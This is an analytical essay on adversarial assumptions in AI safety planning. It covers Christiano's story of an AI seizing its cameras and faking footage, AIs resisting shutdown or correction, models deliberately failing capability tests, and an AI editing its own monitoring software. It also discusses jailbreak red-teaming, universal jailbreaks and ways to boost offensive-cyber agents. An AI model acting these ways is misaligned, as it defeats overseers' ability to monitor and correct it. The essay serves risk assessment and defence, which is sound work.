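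Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. When someone told him that such rapid improvement was unlikely, he answered that the designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer has checked it. If that mechanism works, it doesn't matter whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond. For the same reason, he would let an AI use only methods that an operator has approved, so that safety doesn't depend on the operator noticing a bad one and pressing a button in time.

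Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* checks a whole design by asking what would happen if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be terrible, only ignorance or weakness was holding the AI back, and the designers should treat that as a bug. Arbital compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the code even if no alignment were due for a century, because the fault suggests that the program handles a more general case wrongly.

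The test allows for bounded assumptions and doesn't predict that any AI will be omnipotent. Arbital says it is reasonable to estimate what an AI can really do, and recommends physical barriers as a second line of defence that should hold against "realistic amounts of power". *Non-adversarial principle* compares these barriers to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, although they don't intend it to. So even the people most associated with the unbounded assumption apply it mainly to what the AI would try to do, and accept a bounded one for the physical barriers. A team that followed their approach would fund work on the AI's goals first and the barriers second.

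Nobody knows how to build an AI that passes the test. A sufficiently clever general search for ways to fetch the coffee will include a search for ways to avoid being switched off, and Arbital describes preventing this as a major open problem. A commenter called Paul questioned whether an AI made of many parts must stay safe when one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He didn't expect such large gaps to open unnoticed, and thought the value of preparing for them depended on how plausible they were. The reply was that the AI should detect a gap and suspend itself.

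Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, estimates that making a novel system robust adds at least two years or 50% to its development time, whichever is less, and describes this minimum as very optimistic.

### Christiano's failure stories

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), designs his research around the worst case. In *My research methodology*, he looks for a training method that avoids producing an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, whatever turns out to be true about neural networks. He alternates between proposing a method and trying to think of a plausible story in which it fails, and he rejects the method if he finds even one.

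One of Christiano's examples is an AI that learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan whose video they would rate highest. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than the raters do. In Christiano's story, it finds a plan that quietly gathers resources, takes over the cameras and shows fake footage that people would rate above any real future. He doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but the story is consistent with everything he knows, so he looks for a better method. He might give the raters AI assistants to point out what they missed, and would then try to think of a story in which the assistants fail too.

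Some stories fail too. In one, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom, and people can't connect the atoms to anything they care about. Christiano realised that this was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate a world containing itself. He found no such contradiction in a milder story, where the AI reasons with concepts that are alien to people, so the method that fails in it still needs repair. When every method seems to fail, he checks the stories for contradictions, and may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of them out. His adversary is therefore bounded, but only by the contradictions he can demonstrate and the assumptions he is prepared to state.

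Christiano thinks this can be easier than studying typical behaviour, because it takes less time to invent one failure than to learn how a real network behaves. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He hoped a failed search would at least identify simple situations in which misalignment seems unavoidable. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theory and experiments to go on at the same time.

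Critics object that real networks don't reason as simply as the ones in his stories. He answers that a method that fails on simple reasoning probably won't work on complicated reasoning. He also points to cryptography, whose founders, before they had exact definitions, told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist can specify a mathematical worst case. Under ARC's more recent plan, researchers hope to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from what they can learn about a model's internal algorithm, without waiting for a failure to turn up in tests.

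### Five reasons to assume the worst

Christiano's method is a way to choose problems, and he doesn't claim his stories are likely. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks people often confuse this reason for assuming the worst with others. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, he lists the different reasons and explains how someone relying on each should reply when told a scenario is far-fetched.

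Sometimes an opponent is selecting the bad outcome. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will probably come up with a trap that they miss. Even if only a few of its possible plans are catastrophic, we aren't safer, because the AI is looking for those few. The objector has to show that nothing is looking for catastrophic plans, that none exist, or that they are too hard to find.

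In other cases nothing is aiming at harm, but most of the possible outcomes are harmful. Some researchers believe that training can produce a deceptive model in more ways than it can produce a reliably well-intentioned one. This is a claim about proportions, so a dispute over whether it is far-fetched should be about those proportions. If half of the models that training could produce were safe, the developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one.

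A third reason is the wish for a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. The assumed scenario can be unusually bad, as long as the problem remains solvable. Alignment researchers do something similar when they design a training method assuming they will have no tools for reading a model's internals. They may well expect to have such tools, but they want a method that doesn't rely on them.

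Someone who thinks disaster unlikely might also work on unusually bad scenarios because extra effort changes the odds most there. If a critic objects that such a scenario would be surprising, the reply is again to agree and give that reason for working on it. A pessimist who reasons this way should concentrate on scenarios that are better than expected.

The last reason is that a project can go wrong in many small ways. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't consider this likely, but guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. Each is worth preventing even though it probably won't happen. If a hundred independent failures each had a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 39%.

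Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested that some of these reasons bear on when to believe that things will go badly, and others on when to work on the cases where they do. An opponent who selects bad outcomes, or a set of outcomes that is mostly bad, is a reason to believe that things will go badly. Seeking a general solution and seeking leverage are reasons to work on bad cases, but they aren't evidence of how likely those cases are.

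If a team believes that its model is probably deceiving it, it shouldn't release the model. But if it studies deception because research helps most there, its choice of topic has no bearing on whether to release the model. An outsider who reads only the team's papers could easily mistake the deception scenario for a forecast.

### Training does not aim to harm anyone

Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky, defines the security mindset roughly as the premise that intuitions from computer security predict well which alignment research is hard or valuable. A commenter on his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* thought this definition was incomplete. Computer security intuitions come from a field with human opponents, and gradient descent is not an opponent in that sense because it has no intention of making the finished model harmful or safe.

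Shlegeris caught himself overlooking this shortly before he wrote his essay. The mistake matters because it can lead a developer to misjudge how much an imperfect safeguard helps. Suppose a developer has a check that rejects 90% of the dangerous models that training might produce. If nothing steers training towards models that pass the check, the risk falls by roughly 90%. But if a dangerous model already exists and the developer blocks 90% of its escape routes, the risk hardly changes, because a capable model would use one of the remaining routes.

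Before training has produced a dangerous model, it matters more how common such models are than whether they are possible, and no one has a good estimate of how common they are. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that models seeking influence would also score well in training, because a good score helps them gain influence, but it leaves open how often training would produce such a model.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, divides the danger into ability and incentive. Many alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main model. Training pushes the main model to exploit the helper's mistakes if the helper supplies the reward, but there is much less pressure if the helper only inspects the finished model, which may not know which tests to expect. FAR.AI's researchers doubt that even superintelligent systems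 would be omnipotent, and note that the opponent may be a "relatively stupid optimization process".

FAR.AI researchers don't find limits on the adversary very reassuring. They trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo. An attacker can therefore be much weaker than its target in general and still find a blind spot, so they favour alignment methods that keep working when some of the models involved can be fooled.

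*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* answers the objection more directly. A developer might reward a model for writing good code and penalise every security flaw that reviewers find, assuming that the model will learn to write secure code. A more powerful learner would do no harm if no program could hide a flaw from the reviewers, but if some programs can, training will reward the model whenever it happens to write one, and a more powerful learner will learn to write them sooner. The developer then has an adversary, in the sense that they would be safer if the model were weaker.

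The essay's biological example is an experiment by Michael Wade, who kept several populations of insects and repeatedly selected those with the fewest adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly or ate more of their eggs and larvae. Selection favored all of these changes because each one reduced the number of adults.

One commenter replied that a false assumption can cause a disaster in a system that understands nothing, such as a nuclear reactor, and that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. Both points seem right. The essay's argument is also only conditional. Greater capability makes a false assumption more dangerous, but the number of false assumptions is unknown. That justifies close scrutiny of the few assumptions on which safety depends. It doesn't justify treating training as an unbounded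 adversary, because it doesn't establish that training will find every flaw.

### Danger without a demonstration

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the evidence for the whole argument. They run an AI company and were replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if a theory predicts that future AI will kill everyone but makes no testable prediction about earlier AI, no observation can count against it. They compare it to suspecting that the homemade cookies a colleague brings to the office are poisoned. The cookies might be, since people can share food for all sorts of motives, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence. In November 2025, they wrote that millions of people used AI every day and rarely if ever caught it plotting to kill everyone.

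Hackers' rule for disputes like this is to show a working attack or get out. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* defends the rule ("POC" stands for "proof of concept"). People remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, so anyone who lists every conceivable flaw will look wise later. Inexperienced hackers also tend to "see ghosts", a chess expression for seeing threats that aren't there, because they don't know the small details that make most attacks fail.

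In the post's imaginary example, a security researcher warns a programmer that an oversized message could corrupt the memory of their 1980s network program. The researcher once heard someone describe such bugs at a party. The two discuss the problem in the abstract and agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't have worked. In a second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The researcher spends eight weeks building one, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with a real attack that is worse than expected. The new defence will eventually fail against a cleverer attacker, but it addresses a real weakness.

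The rule suits someone who claims that a particular flaw exists, but it is less fair to someone who doubts that a system is free of serious flaws. Software companies have so often been wrong about this that nobody needs a working attack to distrust a programmer who claims near-certainty. AI developers have no comparable record of failed superintelligent systems, so the analogy with software gives weaker support to both sides. Waiting for one would be reckless, and fully demonstrating the worst case would mean causing it.

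A commenter on *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* proposed a milder rule, under which people show a proof of concept or admit they are unsure. This rule works better for setting priorities because it lets a team spend money on a danger that nobody has demonstrated, provided the team doesn't cite its own spending or stories as evidence that the danger is real.

### Present systems have limits

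Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to become powerful gradually, passing through intermediate stages comparable to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. Developers can find and correct problems at each stage, as they have with successive chatbots. If this is right, a defence only has to handle the next stage, which is close to the assumption behind Google DeepMind's plan.

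Yudkowsky and Soares reply that at some point AI will become able to defeat us, and that whatever keeps it safe after that has to work the first time. A gradual rise in AI capability would still reach that point, but it would give developers more evidence beforehand, and so more chance of discovering which of their assumptions are false.

The amount of evidence available depends on the kind of failure. In 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that work as alignment researchers and reduce one failure at a time, such as deception, with a benchmark to test whether each fix has worked. It distinguished this from tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let an AI agent's errors go undetected. A low measured failure rate is therefore most reliable where the measurement doesn't depend on a person noticing each failure, and much less reliable for an AI that might be hiding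 something.

Another comment on Arbital's page questions the order of the work. In ordinary security, people weigh extra effort against the risk of an attack. In alignment, many proposed methods would fail anyway, for example because they make an AI a hundred times as expensive to run, so the researcher is choosing which failure to fix first. The commenter would first look for methods that could work in practice, and apply the security mindset once some exist.

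This is sensible if security can be added later. The security expert in Yudkowsky's second dialogue says it usually can't, because every part an attacker can reach, and every part connected to it, has to be robust from the start. A reasonable compromise is to run cheap experiments on methods that might fail against a very capable AI, but not to base a company's whole safety plan on one of them.

### Grading the AI

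A set of grades like RAND's could cover the positions between "we have measured the adversary's limits" and "it has none". One proposed hierarchy has four grades.

| Grade of AI | What it can do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaled-up versions of early-2020s methods | Knows most of what is on the internet and can plan to some extent | Copes poorly with unfamiliar situations and can't run any algorithm it likes |
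| 2. Deep learning with major advances | Reads about an algorithm, writes a program for it and runs it; thinks longer about harder problems | Can't reason accurately about problems with too many possibilities |
| 3. Superintelligence | Matches the scientific output of a civilisation and predicts people very accurately | Needs new data to invent distant technologies; still faces the known limits of computation |
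| 4. Unbounded | Searches all possible programs for one that defeats the defence | Nothing |

The purpose is to match each defence to the grades it can withstand. Security always involves trade-offs, and a developer who accepts only defences that work against grade 4 could discard one that would have handled the AI it actually builds.

The grades also separate defences that people tend to lump together when they talk about "superintelligence". Good encryption might hold against a grade 3 AI, which still can't search an enormous number of keys. A human reviewer might fail against the same AI because, according to Arbital, it is extremely likely that a superhuman AI able to communicate with people could manipulate them. The computational limits are also partly a matter of belief, but they are much firmer than a guess about what an AI could persuade someone to do.

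This hierarchy is only a first sketch, and its lowest grade is already out of date. Today's AI agents write and run their own programs, which puts them partly in grade 2. A developer who uses the hierarchy has to decide which grade a new model belongs in before relying on a defence that works only against the grade below.

### A test for the unbounded assumption

A team can decide which assumption to make by asking three questions about each defence.

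1. **Is anything selecting for the failure?** It could be a criminal, a misaligned AI or a training process that happens to reward the failure. If there is nothing, the team should estimate how often the failure occurs and treat it as ordinary safety engineering.
2. **Would the defence survive a large error in the assumed limit?** The team takes its best estimate of the opponent and asks what would happen if the opponent were ten times as capable. Ten is arbitrary, but the team should be able to say what evidence makes a larger error unlikely.
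3. **If the defence failed, would someone notice in time to repair the damage?**

An unbounded assumption is warranted when something is selecting for the failure, the defence wouldn't survive a large error, and nobody could repair the damage. Otherwise, a bounded assumption with a safety margin is usually enough.

A bounded assumption is adequate for payment fraud. Fraudsters search for weaknesses, but a commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* observes that many companies lose a small, fairly steady amount to them every year. Losses a hundred times as large would bankrupt these companies, but they consider that unlikely and decline the elaborate protections their security experts recommend. This decision is sound as long as they can see the losses and nothing suddenly multiplies the number or power of the fraudsters. In the dialogue itself, Yudkowsky's security expert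 character accepts that makers of harmless offline products can fix bugs as they appear.

Model theft is harder to classify because the right assumption depends on the attacker. Thieves search for weaknesses, and a developer can't recall stolen weights. But RAND's experts broadly agreed on what amateurs and criminal gangs can do, so a developer can add a safety margin and plan for a bounded adversary in those cases. The experts disagreed widely about what leading states can do in their top-priority operations, so those attackers are effectively unbounded for planning.

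Suppose a highly capable AI proposes changes to its own monitoring software, and engineers approve each change. Nobody knows which harmful changes the engineers would miss, and one that got through would disable the system meant to reveal the damage. Whether the AI would seek out such changes depends on its goals, which the developer can't yet check. The developer can easily remove this risk by having another team write the monitoring software and giving the AI no access to it, so the mere possibility of harm is reason enough to do so. If the only remedy were to abandon the model, the developer would need evidence about how often training produces models that would abuse the access.

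## Measure the limit and how fast it is moving

A developer who plans for a bounded adversary has to quantify the bound. The measure might be computing time for a codebreaker or money for a thief. For someone who misuses an AI model, it is usually uplift, which is how much the model increases the attacker's chance of success. Any such figure reflects the attackers, tools and prices at the time it was measured, so the developer also needs to know how fast it is changing.

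### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, AI models began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the trial, 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could contribute than how well a developer's safeguards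 worked.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

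The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The other results tended to favor the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The exception was choosing materials for the DNA task, because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

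For someone setting a limit, 2.62 is the most useful of these numbers. The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial also leaves out much of what a real attacker would do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into one project. They were also new to using AI. They had four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist might gain more from AI than these participants did, or less. The models are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating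 their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A different study found much larger effects on tasks done on a computer. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, reports that novices with AI consistently beat an internet-only group on biosecurity tasks, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible if the hard part of laboratory work is manual skill. But the laboratory trial offers little reassurance to a developer worried about cyberattacks, which are carried out entirely on computers.

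### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A released model normally has safeguards, so the developer also needs to know how much they hinder an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how to estimate risk from this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper assumes a bounded adversary, a novice with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

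The developer starts with a red team, people who earn money by getting past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The grades give a curve for each person that shows how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time.

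Account bans would interrupt the red team's work, so the developer only simulates them. It tells the team when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves into an estimate of $E(r)$, the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards.

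The next step is a model of the attackers. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, $a$, and the damage per success, $D$. They also estimate how long attackers keep trying, as a probability density $f(t)$, and the chance $p(t)$ that someone who has invested time $t$ succeeds. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this once with $p_{\text{none}}$, the chance of success if nobody has the AI, and once with $p_{\text{post}}$, the chance with the safeguarded AI. The uplift is the difference, $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$.

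Nobody can measure $p_{\text{post}}$ directly. The developer gets it from $p_{\text{pre}}$, the chance of success with the unguarded model, by adding the time lost to safeguards. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a week when nothing is in the way, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In words, an attacker facing safeguards gets as far as one who isn't, but later.

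In a simplified example with invented numbers, an attacker makes five requests a week, and the red team finds that getting five requests past the safeguards takes an extra week. The attacker's work therefore takes twice as long. Without safeguards, five weeks of work gives a 0.1% chance of success, and longer efforts have a higher chance.

| Weeks invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
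|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3% |

The last column has the same chances of success as the one before it, but attackers take longer to reach them. Twenty weeks with safeguards gives the same 1% chance as ten weeks without them. Weighted by the share of attempts, the average chance of success is 0.13% without AI, 2.3% with the unguarded model and 0.66% with the safeguarded one. If there are 50 attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage, the expected damage per year is $6.5 million, $115 million and $33 million, respectively.

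The safeguarded model therefore adds $26.5 million a year, compared with $108.5 million for the unguarded one. A developer with a limit of $30 million could release the safeguarded model. If the safeguards made an attacker spend three extra weeks for every useful week, the model would provide no uplift.

But the estimate is sensitive to the number of attempts a year, which is an expert's guess. If there were 60 instead of 50, the model would add $31.8 million and exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They suggest a cautious guess for each input, but note that too much caution leads to false alarms.

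The laboratory trial shows that such guesses can be wrong. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected success rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, but both rates were under 7%. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results surprised many experts. This time the forecasters erred on the side of caution by overestimating success, but future forecasts could be too low.

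Clymer and colleagues also want the red team to keep working after release, searching social media and black markets for new ways past the safeguards. The worst find would be a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer any request as if it had no safeguards. In their example simulation, risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because attackers still need months to finish their projects. A developer who can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month has time to spare. Responding this way doesn't work for harms that take a few days or a handful of requests, which they leave as an open problem.

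### When the model is the adversary

If the concern is that the AI itself will act against its developer, capability evaluations can measure the limit. The developer lists what the model would have to do to cause serious harm, such as copying its weights outside the company or hiding a flaw in code that people will review, and then tests whether it can. If the model fails convincingly, the developer can argue that it is safe because it is unable to do the harm, whatever its goals.

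A test shows what a model did on that occasion, so it gives a lower bound on the model's ability, while the developer wants an upper bound. Evaluators try to close the gap by giving the model better tools, more attempts and extra training on the task. Even then, they have to assume that the model is trying. Red-teamers have a reason to try because they earn money when they succeed, but a model with goals of its own might do better by failing.

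Clymer and colleagues rely on a limit of this kind in their safety case. Part of their evidence is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and anyone who reuses the argument for a newer model has to reassess it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves evaluators with less evidence about whether a model failed a test deliberately or because it couldn't do the task.

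### The "bubble" around a tested model

A measured limit can also be out of date on the day of the test, because attackers can improve the model themselves. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes work at Princeton on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. The "bubble" is the range of abilities an attacker can reach by improving the tested model. The underlying paper, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), argues for assessments that search this wider range.

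Wei lists five ways to improve an agent. The attacker can:

- run it on the same task many times;
- let it take more steps;
- rewrite its instructions in the light of earlier failures;
- train it on its own successes;
- rearrange how it plans and uses its tools.

Only the fourth changes the model's weights. The others need no more than repeated access, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent them.

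The simplest method, letting the agent try repeatedly, shows how much a single test can understate the risk. Suppose an agent breaks into a system on 20% of its tries, and each try is independent. The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 89%. This calculation holds only if failed tries don't affect later ones, and a real network might lock the attacker out after the third. The Princeton researchers found that the risk varied a lot depending on whether the effects of earlier actions persisted, and recommend assessing the two cases separately.

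In tests on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises, an attacker could raise the agent's success rate by over 40% compared with the baseline. This took eight hours on one H100, a processor used for AI, and cost less than $36. Of the methods tested, rewriting the instructions had the most potential.

Cyberattacks suit this kind of improvement because the attacker learns immediately whether a break-in has worked, whereas a novice in the laboratory trial might wait days to learn whether the cells had survived. For hacking, an evaluator should report a curve of success at several levels of spending and use the point that matches the attacker's budget. An amateur in RAND's lowest grade has up to $1,000 to spend, so the result for the unmodified model does not represent that attacker.

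### Two factoring records in sixteen days

The best public record of a limit moving comes from RSA, an encryption method that is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge, so that everyone could see how far attackers had got. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) quotes Nadia Heninger, who helped set that year's record, as saying that regular records are necessary for updating recommended key sizes.

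Heninger's team set a record in 2020 by factoring an 829-bit number. The computation took tens of thousands of machines a few months, equivalent to 2,700 years on a single processor core. The record stood for more than six years.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke*, a member of the team that set the previous record in 2020 said that RSA-260 should be about three times as expensive to factor as the number in that record. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Lu used the established method and open-source software. AI coding agents helped move the heavy calculations onto graphics processors (GPUs) and tune them. The main computation took about two weeks and would have cost roughly $414,000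 at market prices. Lu estimates that the longest stage, sieving, became about ten times cheaper.

Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, the record was broken again. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of an 896-bit number and credits Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Weis ran the calculation on idle GPUs.

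The two September records, set within 16 days, both came from the same kind of engineering, applied to software that nobody had optimized this heavily before. Such gains run out, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from this apparent acceleration to the 2,048-bit keys that people use.

A formula gives a better idea of the distance. The work needed to factor a number $N$ by the best known method grows roughly as

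$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

In *New RSA number factored*, Cook uses equations of this kind to rate an 862-bit key as about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key takes nearly 80 times as much work to factor as Lu's number. At Lu's prices, that work would cost about $32 million, which is more than RAND assumes a leading state would spend on a standard operation and far less than it assumes for a top-priority one. An organisation that already owns the machines would pay less, and Ivezic reports Weis's view that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets.

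Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 90 billion times as much work as Lu's number and would cost nearly $40 quadrillion, about 300 times the world's yearly economic output. Another tenfold saving would hardly matter. The formula is rough and describes only one method on ordinary computers, but even a thousandfold error would not change the conclusion.

Attackers may also find a method that the factoring records don't measure. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes researchers who forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key in 1,380 core-years without factoring anything. That is about half the work of the 2020 factoring record, on a longer key. The attack has little practical effect because it applies only to signatures without the usual formatting.

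### When a belief about hardness fails

The factoring records came from running a known method more efficiently. A new idea can move a limit much further, and nobody can predict it from a chart of the computing resources used.

The exponential time hypothesis was a conjecture about every possible method for solving 3-SAT. That problem asks whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With $n$ choices there are $2^n$ combinations. The hypothesis said that the hardest cases need at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero, so better methods could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor. OpenAI's refutation in October 2026 gave a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

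This does not break any cipher in use. "More slowly than $n$" describes what happens as problems grow without end, and implies little about any given size. A method that took $2^{1000n/\log_2 n}$ steps would refute the hypothesis, yet it would be slower than trying every combination until $n$ exceeded $2^{1000}$. You can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem has many more yes-or-no choices than the key has bits, so even a method with a much smaller exponent might be slower than guessing the key. RSA never relied on the hypothesis. Mathematicians have known for decades that factoring takes less than exponential time, and engineers chose the key lengths accordingly. Whether P equals NP matters more for cryptography, and is still an open question.

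Proofs that assumed the hypothesis lose their support. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a stronger version, on which many other hardness results depend, is also false. The refutation also weakens the kind of evidence people have for AES, because the hypothesis had also survived about 25 years of expert effort.

A month later, Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems, which underlie two new US encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), one reviewer described the result as theoretically surprising. Running the attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. At the key sizes in the standards, the new method is slower than previously known attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces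 Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had helped improve an attack on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. The article also says that Claude took about a week to develop its attack on weakened AES, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it. If AI keeps finding attacks faster than people can check them, defenders will more often have to decide how to respond to a result that might be wrong.

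### Falling costs and faster attackers

Most limits on attackers depend on what they can afford. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how such a limit changes over time. Once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor compares the cost with what the capability is worth to them. As the cost falls, the limit weakens even if policy stays the same, because more actors find the capability worth having and whoever is trying to keep it from them has more actors to watch.

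Suppose a dangerous capability costs $64 million to reproduce today and the cost halves every year. The capability is worth at least $64 million to five actors, at least $16 million to 20, and at least $4 million to 100. Five actors have a reason to acquire it now, 20 will in two years, and 100 will in four. After six years it will cost $1 million, which a crime syndicate could afford.

If export controls quadruple the cost, the number of actors still reaches five, 20 and 100, but two years later in each case. In general, if the cost halves every $h$ years, multiplying it by $k$ delays each of these points by $h\log_2 k$ years. Each doubling of the cost therefore adds the same $h$ years, and the delay is always temporary.

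Sytsma also concludes that such controls provide only limited time, though cheaper ways of monitoring many actors can extend it. Sytsma recommends using that time to protect whatever else an attacker needs to turn the capability into harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models have spread. The laboratory trial gives this some support, since many participants who had a capable model were still held up by the bench work. The rate is the weak point, because my example assumes a steady halving, whereas the cost of sieving fell tenfold between one public record and the next.

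AI agents also reduce the time and staff an attack needs. In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet reported both companies' accounts.

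Even by Anthropic's account, the agents got in, so estimates in staff-months, like those in RAND's grades, need to be measured again when attackers can hand the work to agents. This doesn't make every amateur a serious threat, because Cathedral's staff are security specialists, and business software is an easier target than the servers that hold the weights.

### A margin, a date and a list of triggers

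A developer can't measure the limit every day, so the defence has to stay ahead of it between measurements. How large a margin this takes depends on how fast attackers improve and how long the developer needs to respond. Let $h$ be the time in which attackers double what they can do for the same money, $r$ the time between reviews and $d$ the time it takes to replace the defence. An improvement that arrives just after a review goes unnoticed for $r$, and the old defence stays in place for another $d$. If the developer also wants to survive one sudden jump by a factor of $J$, the defence should withstand an attacker stronger than the measured one by a factor of at least

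$$J \times 2^{(r+d)/h}.$$

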